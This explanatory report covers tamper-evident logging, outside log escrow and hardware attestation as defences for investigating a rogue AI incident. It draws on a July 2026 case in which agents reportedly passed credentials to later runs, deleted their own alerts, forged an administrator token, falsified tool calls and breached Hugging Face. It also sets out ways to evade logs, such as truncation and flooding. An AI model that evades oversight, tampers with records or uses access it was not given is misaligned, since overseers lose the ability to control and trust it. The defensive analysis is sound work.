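The agents had little need to copy themselves, because OpenAI kept starting new ones. Before its run ended, an agent could leave messages, files and credentials for the next one. Responders who look only for stolen weights would miss this simpler way for an AI's activity to continue. In July, they could have interrupted it by stopping the tests.

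## Tamper-evident logging

Tamper-evident logging uses cryptography to make changes to a log detectable, even when an intruder has administrator access to the machine that holds it. It may not prevent the changes, and the log's owner has to set it up before the intrusion.

### A chain of hashes

A single hash of a whole log file is awkward to use while the log is growing, because every new entry changes it. In a hash chain, the computer instead calculates a hash for each entry from the entry itself and the previous hash:

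hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the i-th entry, H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end. The first entry uses an agreed starting value in place of a previous hash. Since each hash goes into the next one, the fifth hash depends on all of the first five entries.

Suppose an intruder changes "build machine" to "employee's laptop" in the third entry of the log below. The hashes are invented and shortened to four characters.

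| Entry | Original hash | Hash recomputed after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| 1. 02:10, backup started | a41c | a41c |
| 2. 02:12, backup finished | 07be | 07be |
| 3. 02:14, session opened from the build machine | e93d | 31f9 |
| 4. 02:20, weights file opened | 5b20 | 8d72 |
| 5. 02:31, session closed | c8f6 | f04a |

If the intruder changes only the text of entry 3, an investigator who recomputes the chain gets 31f9 for that entry but finds e93d in the log, which shows where the edit is. If the intruder also replaces e93d with 31f9, the check fails at entry 4, because the stored hash of entry 4 was computed from e93d. Correcting the hash of entry 4 moves the failure to entry 5.

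But the intruder can recompute all three hashes. The hash function is public, and an ordinary computer can calculate millions of hashes in seconds. The log then contains a valid chain that ends in f04a, and an investigator who has only this file can't tell that it once ended in c8f6.

A copy of the old hash exposes the edit if it is stored somewhere the intruder can't write to. If another machine received c8f6 at 02:32, investigators can see that the log no longer matches that hash. The copy has to be of the hash for entry 3 or later, because the edit didn't change the first two hashes. If a company exports the latest hash once an hour, an intruder could therefore rewrite up to an hour of entries undetected.

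*aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that decides which actions an AI agent may take, records its decisions in a chain like this one and numbers each row. Its checking program reports the first break and distinguishes a missing sequence number from a wrong previous hash or an altered row, so an investigator can tell a deletion from an edit. The design has the same weakness as the five-entry example. If a privileged user rewrites the entire table, only a hash stored elsewhere will reveal it.

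### Keys that the machine destroys

An intruder can recompute a plain hash chain because the calculation uses no secret. A keyed hash uses a secret key, but the server needs that key to write new entries, and an intruder with administrator access can read it from the server's memory. In the late 1990s cryptographers avoided this problem by using each key for one entry and then destroying it.

Before logging starts, the owner chooses a random key, K₁, puts it on the server and keeps a copy on a separate machine. The server uses K₁ to compute a keyed hash, or tag, of the first entry. It then puts K₁ through a one-way function to produce K₂, and erases K₁. Anyone with K₁ can easily compute K₂, but recovering K₁ from K₂ is infeasible.

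After 499 entries, the server has only K₅₀₀. An intruder that takes over at that point can derive every later key and forge later entries. It can't calculate any earlier key, so it can't make a valid tag for an altered old entry. An investigator with the owner's copy of K₁ can derive all the keys in order and check the whole log.

Cryptographers say a log has forward security if an attacker who captures the logging machine can't alter or destroy earlier entries without detection. *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) also uses forward security to keep the attacker from reading those entries. Ordinary encryption gives much less protection when the machine still holds the key.

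Forward security requires the server to erase its old keys. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) assumes that nobody can recover a value once the server has overwritten it. That is reasonable for memory but not for a solid-state drive, which may keep old versions of a file in its chips. A snapshot of a virtual machine can also break the assumption. If someone saved the machine's memory on Monday, an intruder who can read the snapshot can take Monday's key from it and forge every entry made since.

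The copy of K₁ is also sensitive, since its holder can forge the entire log. If the owner gives it to an investigator, the accused party could claim that the investigator wrote the incriminating entries. A forward-secure scheme that uses digital signatures avoids this, because the investigator needs only the public key. However, signatures take more computing time.

Investigators also have to work out when the intruder gained administrator access. A valid tag is strong evidence that nobody has changed an entry written before then, but very weak evidence for later entries, because the intruder already had the keys.

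### Cutting off the end of a log

An intruder that can't alter old entries may still be able to delete the newest ones. If it deletes entries 3 to 5 from the example, the remaining two still have valid hashes, valid tags and consecutive numbers, so the log looks as if nothing happened after 02:12. This truncation attack is particularly useful to an intruder because the last entries before it took control are likely to show how it did so.

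The usual remedy is a single running tag for the whole log. Each time the server writes an entry, it combines the entry's tag with the running tag, keeps the result and erases both inputs. A simple way to combine them is exclusive or (XOR, written ⊕), which compares two strings of bits and gives a 1 wherever they differ. After five entries, the running tag is:

T₅ = t₁ ⊕ t₂ ⊕ t₃ ⊕ t₄ ⊕ t₅

To pass off the first two entries as the complete log, the intruder would need T₂ = t₁ ⊕ t₂, which the server has overwritten. XORing a value in a second time cancels it, so the intruder could recover T₂ if it had t₃, t₄ and t₅, but computing those takes three keys that the server has erased.

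The remedy fails if old tags remain readable. Zhao and colleagues show that KennyLoggings, a system from 2020, is vulnerable to truncation because it stores its tags unencrypted beside the log. An intruder can cut the log at any entry and present the tag that was correct at that point. QuickLog2, a later system, prevents this by storing only the running tag. But if one entry is changed, the entire batch fails the check, and the check doesn't show which entry is wrong.

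Nitro, a system built by Zhao and colleagues, keeps a running tag and occasionally saves an encrypted copy of it. An investigator who has the starting secret can recompute these copies and see how far they match. If Nitro saved copies after entries 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 and only the first two match, the first 2,000 entries are intact and the rest are suspect. The researchers tested this on the records of two known attacks, repeating the experiments 20 times. Nitro detected the tampering every time and correctly identified the unmodified entries. In these tests it saved an encrypted tag for every entry, so it could locate the changes more precisely than it would in normal use.

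Tamper-evident logging does not stop an intruder from deleting the log and its tags together. Investigators would then know that someone destroyed evidence but not what it contained, so a company still needs to send copies of its log entries to another machine.

### Proving things about a very large log

Checking a chain is slow when the log is long. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) estimates that proving one entry belonged to a log of 80 million could take 800 megabytes of data with a classic hash chain. The paper's design, a form of hash tree, needed 3 kilobytes.

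To build a hash tree for eight entries, a computer hashes each entry, joins the eight hashes in pairs, and hashes each pair. It repeats this with the resulting four hashes to get two, and then one. The last hash, called the root, depends on every entry.

Suppose an investigator has a trusted copy of the root and wants proof that entry 3 is in the log. The log server supplies entry 3 and three hashes: one of entry 4, one covering entries 1 and 2, and one covering entries 5 to 8. The investigator hashes entry 3 and combines the result with the hash of entry 4, then with the hash for entries 1 and 2, and finally with the hash for entries 5 to 8. If this produces the trusted root, entry 3 was in the log when the server computed that root. To pass off a different entry, the server would have to break the hash function.

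Doubling the number of entries adds one level to the tree and one hash to the proof. A tree with 20 levels holds 2^20 (1,048,576) entries, so a proof for a log of a million entries needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes per hash. A proof for a log of 80 million entries needs 27 hashes.

A tree can also prove that a log has only grown. Suppose an auditor saved the root when the log had four entries, and the server now publishes a root for eight. The new root is the hash of the old root joined to the hash covering entries 5 to 8, so the server only has to send the hash covering those new entries. If the auditor combines it with the saved root and gets the new root, the first four entries haven't changed. Other log sizes can take a few more hashes, but the number grows very slowly with the length of the log.

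Forward-secure logging relies on the server being honest until an intruder takes it over, but Crosby and Wallach assume it may be dishonest from the start. A dishonest server could keep two versions of the log and show them to different auditors, with valid proofs for both. Auditors can catch this only by comparing the roots they have received, and at least one of them has to be honest. Whoever controls the server can also change an entry undetected if they know that nobody will ever check it.

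A tamper-evident log that nobody audits is not much better than an ordinary one, and performance is a poor reason to skip the audits. In Crosby and Wallach's 2009 benchmarks, their prototype handled more than 8,000 audits a second. It added 1,750 entries a second on one processor core, or 10,500 if it left the signing to other hardware. A current machine should do better. Public logs of website certificates now use the same kind of tree as the prototype across the whole internet, according to *NovaFabric* (2026).

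When a company can't afford to keep old logs, the tree also lets the server delete entries under an agreed rule and prove that it deleted no others, whereas deleting entries from a plain hash chain looks the same as tampering. Investigators would still lose the deleted entries, but they would not have to wonder whether an intruder had chosen which ones to delete.

### The gap between an event and its seal

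These methods protect an entry only after the machine seals it by computing its hash or tag. Operating systems usually put new events in a queue in memory, and a separate program processes them a little later. An intruder who gains administrator access in the meantime can change a queued event, and the machine will then seal the false version.

*HARDLOG* (Ahmad, Lee and Peinado, 2022) explains that existing audit systems protect their logs in batches, for example with a delay of tens of seconds, because sending each entry to safe storage immediately would slow the machine too much. On a server that records 10,000 events a second, a 20-second delay leaves 200,000 entries open to tampering. These are the entries from just before the intruder gained control, which investigators need most.

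The HardLog system sends log entries to a separate device that accepts new entries but doesn't let the monitored machine change old ones. For a set list of critical events, the machine waits until the device has the entry. Other entries can take up to 15 milliseconds to arrive, about a thousandth of the usual delay. That is still slightly too slow to protect every entry, because even a simple attack can tamper with one in about 5 milliseconds.

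*CUSTOS* (Paccagnella, Datta and colleagues, 2020) focuses more on speed, since earlier tamper-evident schemes could not keep up with the huge number of events an operating system produces. It leaves ordinary software to create and store the log entries, and uses a protected area of the processor only for the cryptography. Computers on the same network then check one another's logs. This mainly helps people notice tampering sooner, which helps responders act while the intruder is still active.

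Nitro seals each event inside the operating system's kernel, before the event joins a queue. By the time an intruder can use its new administrator access, Nitro has sealed the events that led to that access and replaced the keys. The intruder can still delete those entries from memory, but an investigator will be able to detect the deletion. The design assumes that Nitro has time for one quick calculation between the event and the takeover, and that the intruder could not read the kernel's secrets beforehand.

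Sealing every event takes processor time. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, QuickLog2 increased programs' processor time by 16 to 895 per cent. Nitro's overhead was 10 to 25 times lower in stress tests and 2 to 10 times lower with everyday programs such as a web browser. Its overhead is lower partly because each processor core seals its own events with its own key, so no core has to wait for another. Nitro's log entries are also much smaller, averaging 24 bytes in a simulation of a mail server, compared with 850 for the standard Linux audit log.

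A slow logger also loses evidence, because it drops events when they arrive faster than it can process them. The researchers measured these losses under the heaviest load they tried.

| Test | Nitro | eAudit, which does not seal entries | eAudit with sealing added | QuickLog2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated mail server | 0.4% lost | 1.9% | 36% | 94% |
| Listing file names | 1.9% | 2.7% | 49% | 98% |
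| Repeated reading and writing | 2.2% | 4.9% | 52% | 98% |
| Compiling the Linux kernel | 0% | 0% | 10% | 31% |

A log that is missing 98 per cent of its events is nearly useless to an investigator, however good its cryptography. Nitro's designers ran these tests under deliberately extreme conditions, so the gap between the systems may be smaller in practice. But the third column shows that adding seals to an existing logger can make it lose events. eAudit lost few until the researchers gave it the same cryptography as Nitro without redesigning the rest.

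Investigators also need to know whether a logger drops events before or after sealing them. If it drops one before sealing, the remaining log passes every check and contains no sign of the gap. If it drops one afterwards, the check fails as though someone had tampered with the log.

NoDrop, which isolates the log using a feature of Intel processors, is designed to lose no events, but Nitro's overhead was on average more than 10 times lower. A company might reasonably accept NoDrop's higher overhead on the few machines that hold model weights and use a lighter system elsewhere.

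### Signed logs of AI agents' actions

Nitro's log would record which files an AI agent opened and which connections it made, but not what instruction it was following or who approved the action. Several proposals from 2026 apply the same cryptography to agents' own records.

*NovaFabric* seals the record of a complete agent run as one package, with a signature, a timestamp from a trusted service and an entry in a hash tree. Its cryptography is established, but applying it to a whole agent run is new. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) chains records of an agent's actions locally and periodically puts a hash on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party can easily rewrite. It also describes a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, that defines a common format for agent logs with a SHA-256 hash chain and optional signatures.

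An agent that controls its own machine might be able to use any signing key kept there. *aiAuthZ* avoids this by keeping its keys and rules off the machine that runs the agent. Its hashes cover a digest of each row's contents, so the operator can erase old private data without breaking the chain and still prove what the system decided and when. *Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes that whoever receives an agent's action issue a receipt for it. If an agent sent a payment instruction to a bank, for example, the bank would vouch for what it received, so the agent couldn't hide the payment by leaving it out of its own log.

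*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that if a company keeps a sealed log in its own systems, outsiders still have to trust the company. An AI developer could have reasons to hide an embarrassing incident, even if no agent had tampered with the log.

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires less than these proposals offer. High-risk AI systems must record events automatically, but *Agent Flight Recorder* notes that the records don't have to be cryptographically protected. The requirement takes effect on 2 December 2027 for some systems and on 2 August 2028 for others, according to *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026; a different Zhao from the one who worked on Nitro).

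Another IETF draft, on the identity of AI agents, does require tamper-evident audit records, though a draft has no legal force. The seven fields it requires at minimum include the action the agent requested but not the details of that action, so a log that met this minimum could prove that an agent had sent an email without showing who received it.

Current software is well behind the proposals. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined 16 frameworks for running AI agents and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the framework. Three kept a log that only allows additions, but the framework itself wrote it. The other thirteen had nothing comparable. These ratings came from a language model that read the source code. A second model, from another company, agreed on 15 of the 16 ratings and also found no framework that met the standard.

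### A valid seal on a false record

Dai and colleagues also tested what happens when the program that seals a record writes something untrue. They added a hash chain to the transcript of aider, a coding agent. The harness, which is the software that runs the agent, writes this transcript. In 14 runs, they made the harness leave out a reply from the model, and in another 14 they made it add a sentence the model never produced. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs because the harness had sealed the false transcripts in the normal way. Zhao reports that a log kept outside the harness exposed all 28.

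All 96 July 2026 transcripts with false tool calls would also have passed a hash-chain check, because the entries were already false when OpenAI's system recorded them. But hashes exported during the runs would have let the outside investigators check directly whether any agent had changed an earlier entry.

Records can also be incomplete by accident. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts only one tool call at a time. When a model sent several at once, the harness rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, Dai and colleagues found that 19 records lacked tool calls the model had made, either for this reason or because the harness had rejected an argument in the call. Everything in those records was true, and a seal on them would have verified despite the missing calls.

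Zhao uses an invented case to show what investigators can conclude when a sealed log is incomplete. An agent's signed and chained log lists three emails with attachments to outside addresses, but the company's mail gateway lists four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth email by a route that its log doesn't cover, the logging software may have dropped an entry, or a person may have used the account. Investigators can't tell which happened until another record, such as the gateway's note of which program connected, identifies the sender.

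Zhao also proves a more general result. Suppose investigators want to know whether a person approved every email an agent sent, and they have only records that the agent's side wrote. In one possible history, the agent sent two approved emails. In another, it sent the same two and a third, unapproved one, which it left out of the log. The logs, hashes and signatures are identical in both histories, so any fixed method of judging them must give the same answer. Either "all approved" or "not all approved" would be wrong in one of the histories, so the only safe answer is that the records aren't enough to tell. Better cryptography can't change this, because it would protect the same two entries in both histories.

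The proof assumes that the agent's side can leave actions out. If every email has to pass through a mail gateway that the agent doesn't control, the agent's side can't leave emails out. Violations are also easier to prove than to rule out. One genuine email missing from a complete list of approvals shows a violation, but ruling out violations takes a record that would have caught every one. Responders have much the same difficulty when they try to show that no copy of a rogue AI survives.

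Without a second record for comparison, a careful reader can't reliably tell whether a record has been altered. Dai and colleagues changed one thing in each of 115 agent records and asked AI models and people to identify the altered ones. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49 per cent of the altered records and 5 per cent of the originals. Another model flagged 85 per cent of the altered records, but also 42 per cent of the originals. A panel of people flagged 37 per cent of the altered records and 10 per cent of the originals.

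Comparing each record with an outside ledger of the messages between the harness and the model worked much better. In a separate set of runs, it detected 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. The researchers fixed the comparison rules before they made those records, so they couldn't have adjusted the rules to fit them.

Seals still make an intruder's task much harder, because it can't wait to see which entries investigators look at and then change those entries. It has to falsify each record as the machine writes it, before it knows which actions will matter to investigators.

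## Keeping logs with an outside party

Log escrow means keeping a copy of the logs with a party whose systems the monitored system cannot control. With tamper-evident logging alone, an intruder can still delete a sealed log, or recompute a plain hash chain unnoticed if nobody else has an older hash. Escrow makes up for both weaknesses because the outside party can hold the entries and the hashes.

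Ordinary central logging is a partial step toward keeping logs with an outside party, but the same company usually runs both the central store and the monitored machines, often with the same staff and login system.

### How a working escrow operates

If the file server in the earlier example of the stolen employee password had sent each log entry to an outside party as soon as it wrote the entry, the AI agent could have removed only the local copy of entry 5,120. The outside party would still have had a copy showing the build machine's address.

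The server's credential for sending entries should only let it add new ones. An agent that steals the credential can then add false entries, but it can't delete true ones or read the store to learn which of its traces have survived. Some organisations enforce this with a data diode, a device that can physically carry data in only one direction. The outside party then can't ask the server to resend lost entries, so the server may have to send everything twice.

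The outside store should have its own staff and accounts, and no password, login service or account-recovery mailbox at the AI company should give anyone control of it. This separation is meant to stop a model from getting into the store with a credential it finds inside the company. The OpenAI model that reportedly deleted its own alerts got into the alert platform with a credential it had found in the logs.

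The outside party keeps the log entries in write-once storage, which prevents anyone, including the party's own administrators, from changing or deleting an entry for a fixed period, such as 18 months. Someone could still destroy the disks, and closing the whole cloud account may delete the entries. The storage system also needs a clock that nobody can set forward, or an intruder could make the 18 months appear to be over.

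Sequence numbers don't reveal entries missing from the end of a log, so the server also sends a regular signal, perhaps every ten seconds, with the number of entries it has written. If the signal reports 5,163 entries and the store has only 5,162, the holder knows that one is missing. If several signals in a row fail to arrive, the holder calls the company. However, the signals can continue while some events go unrecorded.

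The company and the holder also have to agree beforehand on who can open the records. If the company has to consent each time, it can delay an investigation into its own conduct.

### Full copies, hashes and encrypted copies

A company can send the outside party every log entry or only hashes of the log. With only the hashes, investigators could prove that someone had altered the file server's log, but they couldn't recover the build machine's address. They would need to find another copy of the log, which they could verify against the hashes.

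Hashes take up far less space than the logs they cover. A company that writes a billion 500-byte entries a day produces 500 gigabytes of logs. Hashing all the entries so far once a minute, at 32 bytes per hash, produces 46 kilobytes a day.

Hashes also reveal very little, unless the data are easy to guess. If a company sends a hash of each entry, someone who knows the log's format and has a list of 5,000 employees could hash 5,000 versions of an entry, one for each name, and look for a match. The company can prevent this by adding a secret random value to each entry before hashing it.

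Encrypting full copies before sending them is a good compromise. With public-key encryption, the server needs only a key that locks the data, so an agent that takes over the server still can't read the stored copies. The company can split the unlocking key among three organisations so that any two can open the copies. But if two of them lose their parts, nobody can read the copies. The holder also can't tell whether the encrypted copies contain anything useful, so the parties should regularly open a sample to check.

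### Proving that everyone sees the same history

A company that keeps its own logs can use a trusted timestamp to prove that a log existed by a certain time. Under the internet standard RFC 3161, the company sends a hash of the log to a time-stamping authority, which returns a signed statement containing the hash and the time. The authority never sees the log. The timestamp doesn't prove that the log was accurate. The company could also get timestamps for two different versions and later produce whichever suits it.

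A public transparency log makes that harder, because anyone can see every hash the company has submitted. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling specify such a log for website certificates in *RFC 9162* and note that the same mechanism could record any kind of data. The log returns a signed timestamp for each certificate it accepts. Anyone with that timestamp can later demand proof that the certificate is in the log, and if the operator can't supply it, the timestamp is evidence that the log has not been run correctly. Website certificates are already public, but an AI company would probably publish only hashes.

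But a hash tree doesn't stop a dishonest operator from showing different histories to different people. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and conclude that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party, but they leave the remedy outside their specification. In *Efficient Gossip Protocols for Verifying the Consistency of Certificate Logs* (2015), Chuat, Szalachowski and colleagues had already proposed a remedy in which the log's users compare the histories they were shown.

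Independent witnesses can do this comparison for everyone. A witness keeps the last hash it signed for the whole log and signs a new one only if the operator proves that the new log only adds entries to the old one. Under the limit Laurie and colleagues give, this proof takes at most 31 hashes, or about a kilobyte, for a log of a billion entries, so a witness needs very little equipment.

Investigators then accept a hash only if enough witnesses have signed it. With five witnesses and a requirement of three signatures, an operator would need six signatures to support two conflicting histories, so at least one witness would have to sign both, which an honest witness would refuse to do. If four signatures are required, the operator has to corrupt three witnesses instead of one, but investigators can't accept new hashes whenever two witnesses are offline.

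### The records collected on 20 July

The investigation of the July 2026 incident would have benefited from an outside copy of the agents' message board. Agents began using the main board on the evening of 8 July, but OpenAI copied it only on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the machines that held it. Greenblatt and his colleagues therefore couldn't rule out that agents had altered the board before it was copied.

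The agents posted messages by creating directories on the package server and using the directory names as the text. A server's request log normally includes these names. If OpenAI had sent this log to an outside holder as the server wrote it, the holder would have had the text of most messages, the exact time of each and probably the address of the machine that sent it.

Investigators could then have compared the outside log with the copy from 20 July. A message found only in the log would have been removed from the board, and one found only in the copy might have been added later. This comparison would have worked best for messages from before 13 July, when agents forged an administrator token for the server. After that, they might have been able to falsify the log before it left the machine.

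A hash of the board alone would have been much less useful. The board was in a cache, a store of temporary copies that software may clear routinely, so the hash could have changed without any tampering.

An outside log would probably have confirmed Greenblatt's view that agents hadn't altered the board much, and investigators wouldn't have had to rely on a judgement about what the agents were able and inclined to do.

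Outside records might have settled other questions. Investigators saw no message-board activity between 26 June and 6 July, and had to rely on OpenAI's assurances that they were missing no critical steps and that the transcripts were unredacted. If OpenAI had deposited a hash of each transcript when the run ended, investigators could have checked for redactions themselves and counted how many transcripts existed.

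At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, and the investigators don't know why. They suspect an outside process killed the agents. A protected log from the software that starts and stops agents would probably have recorded which process it was.

Hugging Face held some outside records simply because it was a victim. Losey reports that on 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials during its clean-up and asked the company to revoke them. Hugging Face replied that it had already done so because someone had used them in the breach of its own systems, and the two companies realised they were investigating the same incident. But agents had also controlled many of Hugging Face's machines, so its records weren't safely out of their reach either.

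### How an escrow can fail

An escrow preserves even false data, including the falsified tool calls in the July transcripts. To expose the false calls, investigators would have needed a record from somewhere the agents didn't control, such as the physical machine that hosted their virtual machines.

An agent can also flood the store with junk entries. If the store can accept 50,000 entries a second and the agent raises the total sent from 50,000 to 500,000, about nine in ten genuine entries could be lost. A separate limit for each machine confines most of the loss to machines the agent controls. The store could also accept entries only from registered machines. Laurie and colleagues address a similar problem in certificate logs by requiring them to accept only certificates that trace back to an approved authority.

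Write-once storage makes flooding expensive for the holder, who can't delete the junk. An extra terabyte a day adds up to about 550 terabytes over 18 months. At $20 per terabyte per month, storing that would cost roughly $11,000 a month. Flooding can also happen by accident, as when agents' heavy use brought down OpenAI's package server on 4 July.

Shared credentials can undo the separation between the company and the outside party that holds its logs. On 19 July, agents read secrets on OpenAI's systems. If one of those secrets had been an administrator password for an outside log store, the agents could have read the records or blocked new ones, though write-once storage would have stopped them from changing or deleting existing entries.

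A collector that forwards logs from 200 servers is a valuable target, because an intruder who controls it can drop or invent entries for all of them. If each server signs and numbers its own entries, the collector can't forge them, and gaps in the numbering show which entries it dropped. A second collector with different administrators could supply the missing entries.

A server that normally sends log entries at once still has to store them while its connection is down, so an agent with administrator access could create a risky delay by cutting the connection. Sealing the stored entries exposes later changes to them, but the outside party holding the logs should still investigate any server that reconnects with a long backlog.

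### Confidentiality, privacy and cost

AI developers have good reasons to be wary of giving complete logs to outsiders. Transcripts can reveal how a developer trains and tests its models. Greenblatt and his colleagues included more than 100 verbatim extracts from agents' reasoning in their private report to OpenAI, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30 to protect its intellectual property. Logs may also contain passwords and customers' conversations, which would make the outside store a target for attackers.

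Privacy law can conflict with write-once storage, because a company may have to delete someone's personal data before the lock expires. The company can handle this by encrypting each person's data with a separate key and destroying the key when it has to delete the data. But an intruder could also destroy evidence by destroying the keys, so the outside party that holds the logs should keep the keys or have to approve their destruction.

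The cost of storage is a weaker objection for a large developer. Losey reports that OpenAI's investigation involved more than seven billion logs. If each log was a 500-byte entry, they would take up 3.5 terabytes and cost about $70 a month to store. Transcripts of 50,000 runs, at five million tokens per run and about four bytes per token, would add only one terabyte. Making the records searchable and paying people to respond to alerts at night would cost far more than storing them.

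### Who could hold the records

| Holder | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Separate team at the developer | No need to disclose secrets | Executives can overrule it |
| Contractor | Experience of running secure storage | Depends on the developer for fees |
| Independent evaluator | Understands transcripts and agents | May be small and depend on the developer for access |
| Regulator | The developer can't dismiss it | Gives a government access to private data |

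A separate team within the developer could start keeping the logs soonest, and this may be enough against a rogue AI if the team's systems really are separate. It does little to reassure outsiders who don't trust the developer.

OpenAI already uses outsiders after an incident. According to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the security company CrowdStrike helped validate the key findings. But METR and Redwood's investigators had no direct access to data on OpenAI's infrastructure and had to ask for each dataset. An evaluator that already held the logs could start work without waiting for the developer to choose what to send.

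A large developer would probably do best to split log-keeping among several parties. A contractor could store encrypted full copies of the logs, while the developer, an evaluator and a regulator each held part of the key. Opening the records would take any two of the three parts, so the developer couldn't block an investigation that the other two supported, and neither of those two could read the developer's secrets alone. The evaluator and the regulator could also keep hashes of the copies to detect any changes by the contractor. This takes more coordination than using a single holder, and the parties would need to practise opening the records before an emergency.

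### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires some companies to keep logs, but its main logging rules don't require them to keep a copy with an outside party. *Article 12*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires high-risk AI systems, which include some used in employment and education, to record events that help people identify risks and monitor the system. It lists minimum log contents only for certain biometric systems. Those logs must include the start and end of each use and the people who verified the results.

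Article 19, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers, the companies that develop the systems or have them developed, to keep these logs for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the systems. Both duties cover only logs under the company's control, and other laws, particularly on data protection, can change the period. Six months is longer than the 90 days that Cisco Talos recommends, but too short for the longest intrusions.

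Logs that meet these rules may still omit what investigators need. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that records of inputs, outputs and tool calls aren't enough when people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from unclear delegation or poor oversight. In a rogue AI incident, the logs might not show whether a person had authorised an action.

The logging duties don't apply yet. Under the revised dates, Articles 12, 19 and 26 will apply from December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and from August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*. The Act's original general start date was 2 August 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* by the law firm Cuatrecasas.

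Article 73, on reporting serious incidents, has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the EU has postponed the rules for classifying systems as high-risk. Article 73 may therefore have little practical effect before December 2027.

The European Commission's *Article 73* gives providers up to 15 days to report a serious incident after they become aware of it. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and two days for a widespread infringement or, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The first report can be incomplete. Some firewalls keep their logs for only seven days, so a company could report on time and still have lost evidence.

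Article 73 also requires a provider to inform the authorities before investigating in any way that alters the AI system and could affect a later evaluation of the causes. That should discourage a developer from retraining a model before anyone else can examine it. But the rule doesn't mention logs on other machines, and once the provider has informed the authorities, it doesn't have to wait for their permission.

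These four articles probably wouldn't have covered the July incident even if all of them had been in force. The provider's reporting duty concerns high-risk systems on the EU market, whereas the main model was an internal research prototype that OpenAI didn't intend to release. The Act has separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models, including a duty to document and report serious incidents, but it's less clear how those rules apply to a model that its developer never releases.

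In US federal courts, a party must preserve relevant records once it reasonably expects a lawsuit, but by then short-lived machines may have disappeared. Losey advises companies not to wait for litigation, and to preserve the raw telemetry, the model's version and permissions, the decisions people made, and any AI analysis used to reconstruct the attack.

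## Hardware attestation

An intruder with administrator access controls the operating system, and therefore what it reports about itself. Investigators can get around this with attestation, a statement of what software the machine has loaded, signed by a separate chip that the operating system doesn't control.

### Measuring a machine as it starts

A computer starts by running a series of programs, each of which loads the next. In measured boot, each program also hashes the next one before running it. Nothing checks the first program, so manufacturers put it in memory that software can't rewrite.

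The hash, called a measurement, goes into a protected register, usually in a small security chip called a Trusted Platform Module (TPM). Software can't write a value of its choice into this register. It can only have the chip hash the old value together with a new measurement:

Rᵢ = H(Rᵢ₋₁ ‖ mᵢ)

Here mᵢ is the i-th measurement, Rᵢ₋₁ is the register's old value and Rᵢ is its new one. Restarting the machine resets the register. The calculation is the same as in a log's hash chain, but an intruder can't overwrite the register.

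Suppose an AI agent replaces a server's kernel with one that hides the agent's programs, and the server then restarts. The hashes below are invented and shortened to four characters.

| Component | Normal measurement | Register | Measurement after the change | Register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware | 5d1e | 9a07 | 5d1e | 9a07 |
| Bootloader | c240 | 31bb | c240 | 31bb |
| Kernel | 77f3 | e06c | 1b98 | 4d52 |
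| Monitoring program | 8ea5 | b7d9 | 8ea5 | 02fe |

The monitoring program hasn't changed, but the register ends at 02fe instead of b7d9. The altered kernel can't correct this, because the bootloader recorded the kernel's measurement before the kernel started running. With full-length hashes, it is infeasible to find a further measurement that would return the register to the expected value.

The server also keeps an ordinary list of its measurements, which shows that the kernel is the component that changed. An intruder could edit the list, but the value calculated from an edited list will not match the one in the register.

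### Who checks the result

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, RFC 9334) names the parties involved. The server is the Attester. A Verifier compares the server's measurements with expected values from a Reference Value Provider, such as the company that wrote the software. An Endorser, typically the manufacturer, vouches that the signing key belongs to a genuine chip. The Relying Party acts on the Verifier's result, and in an investigation could be the responder who decides whether to reconnect the server.

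The Verifier first sends a nonce, an unpredictable number that it uses only once. The TPM signs the nonce together with the register's value. The Verifier then checks the signature, the nonce and the value. Without the nonce, an intruder could save a good attestation and send it again later. Blocking the check doesn't help the intruder, because a Relying Party should treat a machine as untrusted until a valid result arrives.

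### What investigators gain

Intruders could hide changes from Ivanti's checking tool when it ran on a gateway they controlled. A TPM's attestation may also have to pass through a compromised operating system, but that system can't alter it without invalidating the signature.

Investigators can also use saved attestations to work out when a server's software changed. A TPM's attestation includes a count of restarts. Suppose a server attests every hour, and between 02:00 and 03:00 its register value changes and its restart count goes from 41 to 42. Investigators then know the server restarted with different software during that hour, even if its own log shows no restart. The outside party that holds the company's logs could keep the attestations too.

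Every software update changes the register's value, so investigators have to check a changed value against the company's record of updates before attributing it to an attack. Measured boot normally covers only the programs that start the machine, so a file of stolen weights or a stolen password could be on the disk even when the value is correct.

### Confidential computing

Measured boot identifies the software that runs a machine. Confidential computing protects a program from that software and from the machine's administrators. The processor sets aside a trusted execution environment (TEE), encrypts the TEE's memory and signs a measurement of what was loaded into it. Intel's SGX protects part of a program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect whole virtual machines.

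A developer could use attestation to limit where its model can run. Birkholz and colleagues describe a service that releases a model, or the key to decrypt it, only after a device passes attestation. If the developer stored the weights only in encrypted form, an agent that copied them to an ordinary rented server couldn't run the model. The agent would have to steal the key too, or copy the weights after a TEE had decrypted them.

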